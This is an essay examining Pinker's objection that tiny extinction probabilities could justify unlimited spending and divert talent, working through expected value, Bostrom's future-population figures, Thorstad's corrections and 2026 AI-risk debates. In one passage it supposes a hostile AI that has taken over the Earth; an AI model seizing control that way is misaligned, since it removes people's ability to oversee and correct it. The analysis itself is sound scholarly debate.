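# The moral-hazard objection: can a tiny chance of human extinction justify unlimited spending and draw talent from known problems?

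## The objection and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some lesser disaster that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, nuclear war and uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers, scientists and donors hold that these risks deserve substantial money and talent even if the chance of disaster is small, because so much would be lost. The moral-hazard objection is that this reasoning would justify any amount of spending on any danger someone imagines to be existential, and that it draws talented people away from problems that everyone agrees are real.

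The objection takes its name from a remark the psychologist Steven Pinker made in June 2020, in a podcast conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, so Pinker's opponents hosted the conversation.

### What Pinker said

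Pinker spent most of his time on whether AI could plausibly wipe out humanity, which he doubted. He then turned to the fallback position that even if the odds are small, the damage would be so great that the risk deserves attention. He attributed an argument for this to people who study existential risk and to the "Rationality community", a loose network of mostly online writers who try to apply probability theory to everyday belief and choice. According to this argument, extinction would prevent all the descendants that people now alive might have before the sun expands from existing. On wilder assumptions, it would also prevent a far larger number of minds that run on computers or live in other solar systems. The harm is therefore "basically infinite", and multiplying it by even a minute probability still gives a catastrophic result, so the size of the probability stops mattering.

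Pinker answered that the same argument works for any scenario that is not logically impossible, such as the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. A defender of the argument can agree that the probability is tiny and still insist that somebody work on it. Pinker feared a free-for-all in which any supposedly existential risk "could justify any amount of expenditure". People clever enough to see dangers that common sense would miss might spend their time on a fruitless pursuit instead of the documented problems that need them: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease.

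Pinker's gerbil-worrier asks only for "some brain power", but a few sentences later Pinker is talking about any amount of expenditure. He did not spell out the connection, but the list of logically possible catastrophes has no end, so even a little effort on each would exhaust any budget. He also hedged, saying that he feared this outcome and wondering whether multiplying an infinitesimal probability by an infinite harm was the right way to allocate talent. He did not say flatly that work on AI's existential risk was misallocating "our worry budget" until near the end, after Russell had rejected the comparison between gerbils and a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He gave no count of people or dollars in either passage.

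Pinker had made part of this case in 2018, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He warned that false alarms can do serious damage and that humanity has a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He argued that people are bad at judging small probabilities, so they imagine scenarios instead, and two that are equally easy to picture may seem equally likely. If climate change and nuclear war are listed alongside runaway nanobots, he reasoned, the public will worry no more about the real hazards than about the science fiction. Worse, some people will conclude that everything is hopeless. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

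In that 2018 essay, Pinker objected that a stated probability of .001 or .0001 for such an event is little more than a report of somebody's confidence. He did not discuss multiplying the probability by near-infinite harm. The scarce resource he worried about was mainly public concern and political will in 2018, and the working lives of clever people in 2020. An opinion survey could therefore help test the 2018 version of the objection, but it would be nearly useless for the 2020 version, where the evidence has to come from jobs and grants.

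In 2023 Steven Pinker criticized people who worry about AI extinction in an email exchange that the writer Richard Hanania published. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted one of the harsher paragraphs in its post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. In it Pinker accused them of stringing together dubious assumptions, so that their ignorance compounds with each one. (If an argument needs ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole argument has a probability of about 11%.) He saw the same habit in parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where giving does the most good. He said those parts had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of a galaxy full of supercomputers that host trillions of uploaded minds. Pinker was mostly arguing that the probabilities are low, and he mentioned no budget. His malaria comparison hints at diversion from known problems,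 but a change in what people talk about doesn't show that they changed what they fund.

### Two claims that can come apart

The 2020 objection consists of two claims. The unlimited-spending claim is that expected-value reasoning would justify any expenditure on any risk that someone imagines to be existential. The diversion claim is that work on such risks takes scarce talent and money from documented problems. Pinker combined them in a couple of sentences, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. You could settle the unlimited-spending claim by reasoning alone, because it concerns what follows from a method of calculation, whereas the diversion claim concerns what people do and where money goes.

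Suppose a donor accepts the gerbil argument in full and funds an institute to defend against gerbils, using money that would otherwise have bought a yacht. The institute hires three retired zoologists. Its reasoning is as bad as Pinker says, but it has taken no people or money from climate research.

If astronomers found a large asteroid and calculated, from good measurements of its orbit, a 2% chance that it would hit the Earth in fifteen years, governments would pull thousands of physicists and engineers off other work, including some on batteries and reactors that would have cut carbon emissions. Hardly anyone would object, though this would divert far more talent than any institute for existential risk has. Pinker probably wouldn't object either, since in the 2018 essay he listed tracking and deflecting asteroids among the feasible ways that technology can protect humanity.

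So a finding of diversion alone would not prove Pinker right, because the work people left must also be worth more than the work they took up. And a proof that the reasoning has no stopping point would not show that anybody follows it that far. The two claims do partly support each other, because if the method sets no limit, a diversion that is harmless today could in principle grow indefinitely. But that is a concern about what might happen, and it needs evidence that people actually follow the method when they spend.

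### Expected value, opportunity cost and marginal effect

Suppose that a charitable foundation has $100 million to give away. The foundation is invented, and every figure attached to it is illustrative. It can pay for a vaccination programme that is certain to save 10,000 lives, or for a project with one chance in a thousand of preventing an outbreak that would kill 20 million. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Counting value in lives saved:

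- Vaccination: 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 lives
- Outbreak project: 0.001 × 20,000,000 = 20,000 lives

The outbreak project has the higher expected value, although it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of achieving nothing. Pinker used the phrase "expected utility", which is calculated the same way, except that each outcome is measured by how good it is (its utility) instead of by the number of lives or dollars.

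The example also reproduces the pattern Pinker dislikes. If the project's chance of success drops to one in a million, its expected value falls to 20 lives, so the foundation should vaccinate. But if an advocate points out that the outbreak could end the species, and puts the lives at stake, including future generations, at 100 trillion, the project is worth 100 million expected lives at the same one-in-a-million chance. Even if the probability is a thousand times smaller, the project is still worth 100,000 expected lives, ten times as many as the vaccination programme. Each time a sceptic lowers the probability, the advocate can offset it by assuming more descendants, and nobody has a good way to check either number. If the harm were infinite, the sceptic could not win at all, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity.

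Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing given up when money or people go to something else. If the foundation backs the outbreak project, and vaccination was its best alternative, the opportunity cost is 10,000 lives. A researcher who takes up existential risk gives up one other job, which may not have been in any of the four fields on Pinker's list, so the list doesn't show that each such move slows progress on all four documented problems.

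The marginal effect of a contribution is what the next dollar or person adds, not the size of the whole problem. Alzheimer's disease is an enormous problem, but no single donor can pay for the whole solution. If the best laboratories already have all the money they can use, another million dollars may pay for work that nearly repeats existing research. In a field with three researchers, the same million could hire several more, though it could also achieve nothing if nobody in that field knows what to try. Pinker is right that the documented problems are real and unsolved, but the next dollar may still do little for them.

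### Moral hazard, in economics and in Pinker's use

Economists use "moral hazard" more narrowly than Pinker did, to mean that a person takes more risk, or less care, because somebody else will bear the cost. Insurance is the standard case. Suppose a woman owns a $1,000 bicycle and has a 10% chance of losing it to theft in a given year. A good lock costs $40 a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Without insurance she should buy the lock, since it saves her $80 a year in expected losses. With full insurance a theft costs her nothing, so she doesn't buy the lock, and the insurer's expected payout is $80 a year higher than if she had. Insurers respond by making customers share the loss. If she has to bear the first $600 of any theft, the lock saves her an expected $48 a year, so she buys it.

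Pinker used "moral hazard" to describe a style of argument that makes an exotic problem look more important than it is and that especially tempts intelligent people. An economist would more naturally call that a misallocation of resources, because nobody in Pinker's case grows careless as a result of being insured against a loss. The case comes somewhat closer to the technical sense if the researcher enjoys the fascinating problem while patients with Alzheimer's disease suffer from her absence. But many ordinary choices leave other people worse off in this way, such as a gifted chemist's decision to become a chess professional.

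The economists' version of moral hazard appears on the other side of the dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", in a post quoted by the science writer Philip Ball in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. If Coxon is right about the danger, the companies stand to profit from a risk whose losses would fall almost entirely on other people. Their staff would die too, so the companies are far from fully protected, but their position is closer to that of the bicycle owner than anything in Pinker's example.

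### The dispute in 2026

Coxon's resignation brought the argument to a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Critics replied within days. Most of them were making different arguments from Pinker's, although the arguments sound alike.

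Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was asked to choose between worrying about an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same. He told two New York Times reporters, Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* that it was "no contest" and that he would worry about the virus. Because the harm is the same in both cases, his answer is a judgement about probability. It does not depend on near-infinite stakes, and he did not say that anyone had left virus research for AI. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, also made a judgement about probability when he spoke to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He ranked extinction by AI with the chance that aliens land tomorrow, and named biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as the real existential risks. His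 aliens resemble Pinker's gerbils, but Pinker used the gerbils to attack a rule for making decisions, whereas Kaplan was only saying that the event is very unlikely.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to the diversion claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), because he discusses money. He disputed the prospect of extinction by 2030. He also estimated that "Doomers" have attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars in funding, and said that none of the safety work they sponsored had produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. That would mean the money was badly spent. Pinker's claim also requires that the money would otherwise have gone to something like pandemics or Alzheimer's disease. Marcus instead thinks that talk of doom has backfired by making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear it as a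 sign of how potent the product is. This could be true even if the people who funded AI safety would otherwise have given nothing to medicine.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued mainly that fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child sexual abuse material need legislation now, and that talk of extinction may serve as a smokescreen for them. He also thought that the 10% figure in circulation seemed to come from nowhere, but in Prospect he said explicitly that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities. The complaint is at least three years old. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in Noema objected that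 this could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

Ball and Pinker both recognize that people cannot attend to everything, but they want the freed attention to go to different places. If every regulator who now reads about superintelligence switched to deepfakes, Ball would have what he asked for, but Alzheimer's research would gain nothing. Pinker's 2018 complaint applies better to the 2023 statement, which does what he warned against by listing a speculative danger with two documented ones. Its signatories presumably hoped that this would make people take AI more seriously, whereas Pinker predicted that such a list would make them take nuclear war less seriously.

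In the autumn of 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined in an open letter. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, starting with whether machines can exceed human intelligence. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

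Those probabilities are not tiny. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a one-in-five chance of extinction comes to 1.6 billion expected deaths, without counting future generations or uploaded minds. So even if Pinker thinks Alexander's estimate is absurd, he cannot say that Alexander needs a near-infinite harm to make the risk look serious. The unlimited-spending claim is aimed at people who concede that the probability is minute and still want the money. At one in a billion, the expected deaths among people now alive come to eight, and the rest of the case for spending has to depend on the value of people who do not yet exist.

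## Putting a value on avoiding extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves. In 1984 he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believed the opposite.

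If only the people alive at the time counted, he would be wrong. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first war kills about 8.1 billion, and the second kills those people and the remaining 82 million. But the survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Nearly all the people who could ever live may therefore be still to come, and the second war would prevent all of them from existing.

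### Where the large numbers come from

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live around other stars. Each year of delay in settling them wastes energy that could have supported people, but the stars will last for billions of years. If a billion years of settlement are at stake, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of them, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore care far more about safety than about speed. Bostrom called cutting existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, quotes this phrase and disagrees with it.

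Bostrom gave two estimates of the number of future lives in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The smaller assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and keeps a population of one billion for a billion years, with each person living for a hundred years. That makes a billion lives a century for ten million centuries, or 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation.

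The larger number is 10⁵² lives. It depends on the assumption that future minds will run mostly on computers our descendants build across the reachable universe. To count each of these lives like a human one, you also have to assume that such minds are conscious and that their lives are worth living. Even after giving the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

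A reader tried to reproduce that sum in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and the cut in risk is 10⁻²⁰, so the product is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10²⁰. If 10⁵² is the right starting point, he understated the value by a factor of ten billion. Even an error that large would not change the conclusion, because both results are vastly larger than the number of people alive.

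### What the foundation gets for $100 million

The invented foundation from the previous section again has $100 million, with two new options. It can buy bed nets against malaria. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on nets saves a life, so the money saves 20,000 lives. Or it can pay for an imaginary project that lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million, say from 10% to 9.9999%. The number of lives it saves in expectation depends on who counts:

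- The 8.2 billion people now alive: 8,200 lives
- Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives: 10 billion lives
- Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives: 10⁴⁶ lives

The bed nets are more than twice as cost-effective as the project by the first count. By the second, the project is 500,000 times as cost-effective as the bed nets, though its cost and chance of success are the same. Even if GiveWell's price is wrong by a factor of ten, the project is still far more cost-effective by the second count.

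Reversing the calculation gives the smallest cut in extinction risk that would still match saving 20,000 lives. Counting only people alive now, the foundation needs a cut of about 2.4 in a million. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, it needs a cut of 2 in a trillion (2 × 10⁻¹²), roughly the chance of getting 39 heads in a row from a fair coin. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, it needs a cut of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, roughly the chance of 158 in a row.

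The unlimited-spending claim fits the last case well. Nobody could show that a $100 million defence against Pinker's killer gerbils has less than a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of saving humanity, so anyone who takes 10⁵² at face value has no good reason to refuse to fund it. With 10¹⁶, the threshold is 2 in a trillion, and a sceptic can at least argue that the gerbil defence falls below it. With 8.2 billion, most far-fetched schemes fail easily. The case for unlimited spending therefore depends mainly on the number the foundation picks for the size of the future. Whether a chance as small as 10⁻⁴⁸ should count at all is a separate question.

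These sums also favour the project because they count its effects on the distant future but not those of preventing malaria. Children who survive malaria have children of their own, and Thorstad notes broad agreement that better health helps economies grow. He calls leaving such benefits out of the comparison a strong concession. No one knows how large they are over a million years, but the foundation has no good reason to set them at exactly zero while crediting the project with 10¹⁶ lives.

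### Truly infinite harm is a different argument

Pinker described the harm as "basically infinite", but 10⁵² is a finite number, and infinity behaves differently in the calculation. Blaise Pascal used infinity in the seventeenth century to argue that people should believe in God. In the standard version of his argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets it out, believing brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. If p is the probability that God exists, and f the value of believing when God does not exist, then:

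Expected utility of believing = ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

The expected utility of not believing is finite, so believing wins for any p above zero.

The arithmetic behind Pascal's wager also works for the alternatives to believing outright. Suppose you toss a coin and decide to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected utility as believing outright. The same is true of any plan that leaves some positive chance of coming to believe, including a plan to believe only if you win the lottery. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* traces this objection through several philosophers, most recently Alan Hájek in 2003.

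The foundation runs into the same problem if extinction is infinitely bad. Its project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an infinite loss, so its expected value is infinite. But one of the 20,000 children the bed nets save might grow up to be the epidemiologist who stops the last plague. Because that chance is above zero, the bed nets also have infinite expected value. So does Alzheimer's research, and perhaps even buying a yacht, if the purchase has some tiny chance of helping to prevent extinction. The foundation can't use expected value to rank these options, or to show that spending $100 million is better than spending $1, as long as the dollar has some chance of helping. The calculation therefore permits unlimited spending on the project, but it also permits spending the money on any of the alternatives.

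*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replies to Hájek that people should update when they get new evidence. Someone who has seen the coin land tails must recalculate the plan's expected utility instead of using the chance it had before the toss. This may prevent people from using the coin to avoid Pascal's conclusion. But it does little to help the foundation, because bed nets and biology projects would both still have some chance of preventing extinction, however often the foundation updated.

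A more promising repair is to add a rule that when two options both have infinite expected value, you choose the one with the higher probability of securing the infinite good. The foundation could then rank its options again. But it would have to give up any finite benefit, however large, for the slightest improvement in the chance of survival. It would have to let every malaria patient on Earth die if that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Spending would then have no limit at all, but this conclusion requires both a truly infinite harm and the extra rule.

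The harm is probably not infinite. Another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, points out that humans can only ever affect a finite region of space, and that philosophers have not settled how to make decisions with infinite values. If "basically infinite" means huge but finite, there is always some probability below which the foundation should buy bed nets instead. If it means literally infinite, there is no such threshold, but the options also can't be ranked unless someone adds the rule about probabilities. Bostrom's numbers, 10¹⁶ and 10⁵², are finite, so a critic has to ask whether they are reasonable estimates.

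### Three corrections to the number

When the foundation multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by one in a million, it assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive the next ten million centuries. Thorstad thinks much of the exaggeration comes from this assumption.

His first correction separates the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over a long one. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of going extinct at some point in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, r has to be below about two in a million. Yet people who worry about existential risk often put it at 15% to 20% this century, and the philosopher Toby Ord put it at one in six. So even Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point may require a risk per century roughly a hundred thousand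 times lower than those estimates, kept up by every generation for a billion years. The foundation can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but it can't do much about the risk hundreds of millions of years from now.

The second correction is for background risk, the danger from everything the project does not address. If a laboratory prevents a pandemic, the people it saves could still die in a nuclear war. Bostrom's Earth-bound scenario has 10¹⁶ expected future lives. When Thorstad adds a constant background risk, that number falls to 10¹² if the risk is 0.1% a century, 10¹¹ if it is 1%, and 4 billion if it is 20%.

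He also applies the correction to a well-known estimate from 2017, in which the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its size. They assumed ten billion people living on Earth for a million years, which puts 10¹⁶ years of life at stake, and used three methods to estimate how often such catastrophes would happen. By one of these methods the spending came to $18–50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so biosecurity looked like a bargain. He then recalculated:

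| Cost of saving one year of life | 20% risk each century | 1% risk each century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate (no background risk) | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| With background risk | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| With background risk, and lowering biological risk in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

At a 20% background risk, the two corrections together make biosecurity about 2,000 times more expensive than in the original estimate, and hundreds of times more expensive than bed nets. At 1%, the background risk alone changes nothing, but biosecurity is still less cost-effective than bed nets if the spending protects only the present century. One of the other two methods gives much lower costs, at $13–50 per year of life with a 1% background risk, even after both corrections. Thorstad has therefore shown that biosecurity's ranking against malaria prevention depends on the background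 risk, which the original estimate left out, but he has not shown that biosecurity is a bad buy.

The third correction is for population dynamics. Bostrom asked how many people the Earth could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will actually have. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. The average is well below two in many countries, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

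Fertility could recover if groups that have large families gradually become a larger share of the population, or if technology makes children easier to raise. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not reverse the decline. These points are sensible for the next century or two but much weaker for the next million years, because humanity would die out this way only if people kept having too few children through every change in culture and technology.

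Thorstad therefore also tries the philosopher Christian Tarsney's more optimistic model, in which humanity starts to settle the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compared spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on health, and found that preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the later risk is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad allows settlers a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the threshold drops to about 0.15%, so the later risk has to be almost ten times lower for preventing extinction to remain the better choice.

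This third correction applies to human beings, who decide for themselves whether to have children. It does not reduce Bostrom's 10⁵², because someone could program digital minds to copy themselves until they run out of computers. Thorstad accepts that his argument makes such minds more important to the case for a huge future. That probably does not help the advocate, since the 10⁵² now depends even more on the assumption that readers find hardest to believe.

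### Why a high risk can lower the value of survival

People who want more spending on reducing existential risk usually say the risk is high, and their critics say it is low. *High risk, low reward* argues that each side's claim may support the other side's position.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the risk of extinction in every century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r, which is five centuries' worth when r is 20% and a hundred when r is 1%. Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f of its present size. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the project is worth:

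f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, because later centuries would remain as dangerous as before. By contrast, an absolute cut of one in a million is worth a millionth of v/r, so the foundation's project is twenty times more valuable if the risk per century is 1% than if it is 20%.

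More generous assumptions raise the value of cutting the risk by less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would be worth only five-ninths of a century to the foundation. If instead the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, cutting only this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as this century.

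A century of human life still has enormous value. If ten billion people live in a century, lowering this century's extinction risk by ten percentage points would be worth a billion lives, and any government that could buy that reduction for $100 million should do so at once. The argument removes the near-infinite number from the calculation, but it doesn't show that existential risks deserve no money.

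Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the chief one, reply that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it first gains the power to destroy itself. If it learns to control that power, it may be safe for a very long time. An analogy in *High risk, low reward* shows why the length of the danger matters. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should go to great lengths to survive, because if she does, she will probably have a long life. If the same daily risk lasted for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, so she might as well enjoy the week.

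The same holds for humanity. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century for two centuries, then drops to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of life. If the 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries, the value drops to three centuries of life. If it lasts for fifty, the value is a tenth of a century, the same as if the risk never fell.

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how this would reduce the risk by the factor of a thousand or more that the argument requires. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most people worried about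 extinction think it comes from technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the risk from all natural causes this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for the total risk. A colony on Mars might not survive a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth.

These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass. But Thorstad leaves out what may be the strongest version of the reply, in which an advanced AI ends the time of perils by managing the other risks for humanity. He thinks this version raises too many questions for one paper. Doubt about whether the danger will pass is also not enough to bring the expected value down. The table shows what the foundation's project is worth under different assumptions. The middle rows use ten billion lives a century, as several of Bostrom's successors do, and every figure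 for the project is illustrative.

| Assumption | Lives that depend on surviving this century | Expected lives saved by the project | Compared with bed nets (20,000 lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.2 billion | 8,200 | 0.4 times |
| People now alive, plus 20–30 billion future births | 28–38 billion | 28,000–38,000 | 1.4–1.9 times |
| 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | 50,000 | 2.5 times |
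| 1% risk in every century | 1 trillion | 1 million | 50 times |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80 trillion | 80 million | 4,000 times |
| Bostrom's Earth-bound future, with no later risk | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | 500,000 times |

If the foundation is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives a 1% chance to the two-century time of perils, the project saves about 850,000 lives on average. That is still 42 times what the bed nets save, and nearly all of it comes from the scenario that the foundation thinks is 99% likely to be false. The project would lose only if the foundation were almost certain that the optimistic scenario is false, or had some reason not to simply average the two, so it is not enough for Thorstad to find that scenario unproven.

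### Whether merely possible people count

The foundation can accept that the future is huge without having to spend everything on survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would be authoritarian and make every later century 5% worse. Humanity would have a 99% chance of the full value of the future without this government, and would be sure of 95% of that value with it, so refusing it is better even for someone who cares only about the far future. The paper argues that decisions made this century about AI, space and political power could have similarly permanent effects. If so, working on existential risk means forgoing other benefits as large as the ones it is supposed to bring.

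Another way to shrink the number is to deny that value keeps rising in proportion to the number of people. Hardly anyone would trade a future with a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has a ceiling, in which case filling more galaxies with happy people would add very little. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects a ceiling because the value of helping people today would then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or are living on distant planets, which seems absurd. Value also has no obvious floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. A tiny chance of a vast hell would then outweigh all the good that humanity could achieve, and extinction might start to look attractive.

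A more radical view is that people who might never exist do not count at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a version of it in 1973, arguing that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child exists to miss out. Similarly, extinction would be terrible for those who die in it, but the 10¹⁶ people who never exist as a result would lose nothing. Thorstad observes that this view can cancel the value of even an astronomical number of future lives, because it gives each one zero weight.

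The view appeals to many people until they compare two possible lives for the same child. Suppose a couple could have a daughter with a good life, or the same daughter with an even better one. If having her in either case is exactly as good as having no child, then the two lives must be equally good, which they plainly aren't. A defender can answer that creating someone is neither better nor worse than not creating her, and not equally good either. But then the foundation cannot compare some of the outcomes it must choose between when deciding how to spend its $100 million.

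Dismissing the 10¹⁶ by counting only harms to particular people also removes part of the case for acting on climate change, one of Pinker's documented problems. A law that closes coal plants changes where people work and whom they meet, so within a few generations it also changes who is born. Most of the people who suffer from unchecked warming in 2200 would not have existed if the world had checked it. Unless their lives are so bad that never existing would have been better, it is hard to say that the coal made them worse off. The part of the case that concerns people already alive is unaffected.

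Uncertainty causes the same problem here as it did with the time of perils. If the foundation gives even a 1% chance to the view that future people count fully, and averages across moral views as it does across factual ones, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ becomes 10¹⁴ and the project still comes out ahead by 5,000 to one. Many philosophers doubt that moral views can be averaged this way, because the views share no common unit of value.

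Someone who gives no weight to future people may still care a good deal about extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written. Using a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, it estimates that each would lose 32.5 years on average if everyone died tomorrow. It argues that even fairly small cuts in the risk could be good value. For the foundation, with 8.2 billion people, the project saves about 270,000 years of life. The bed nets save about a million at Thorstad's figure of $100 per year of life, partly because malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years ahead of them.

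On this count, the bed nets come out ahead by nearly four to one. But the foundation assumed that its project would lower the risk by one in a million. If the true figure were four in a million, the project would come out ahead even without counting any future people.

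## Estimating the probability and one's own share in reducing it

The foundation should check whether the probability of human extinction from AI is minute before deciding how to treat minute probabilities. Pinker used killer gerbils to represent every exotic danger, but it is far from obvious that extinction from AI is as improbable.

### Killer gerbils and expensive machines

One way to test an argument for worrying about some danger is to replace the danger with killer gerbils. If the argument works just as well, it gives no particular reason to worry about the original danger. "AI could conceivably wipe us out, and extinction would be terrible" fails this test, because gerbils could also conceivably wipe us out, and extinction would be just as terrible.

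Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute conversation that nobody is trying to make killer gerbils. If people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed billions of them, he said, Pinker would surely ask whether this was a good idea before dismissing the concern. Russell's argument passes the test because it starts from what people are building. He did not break his figure down. Funding for generative AI, the branch that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report, cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). That is only one branch, so it can't confirm Russell's total, but it does show that people are spending heavily to develop AI.

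Pinker answered that the money is not going into "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer" that have the power to kidnap people. He has a point, because the investment shows that many people want powerful AI and may get it, but not that the result would kill anyone. People also spend hundreds of billions of dollars on cars, so heavy spending on a technology is not in itself evidence that it threatens humanity. Russell's reply does show that AI is more than a logically possible catastrophe, so a funder can take it seriously without taking every logically possible catastrophe seriously.

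In 2020 Russell himself did not think it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He expected some early warnings. If people then couldn't work out how to prevent the disaster, he thought they would probably restrict further development or find a way to make the machines provably safe. This forecast assumes that people will take the danger seriously, so it isn't a reason to stop existing safety work. But an extra safety researcher may add very little if the warnings and restrictions would come anyway.

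In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the human species. He also considered the objection that such a low bar would prohibit almost everything. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes an incredible threat so large that an expected-value calculation favors giving in. Price found the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, where "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

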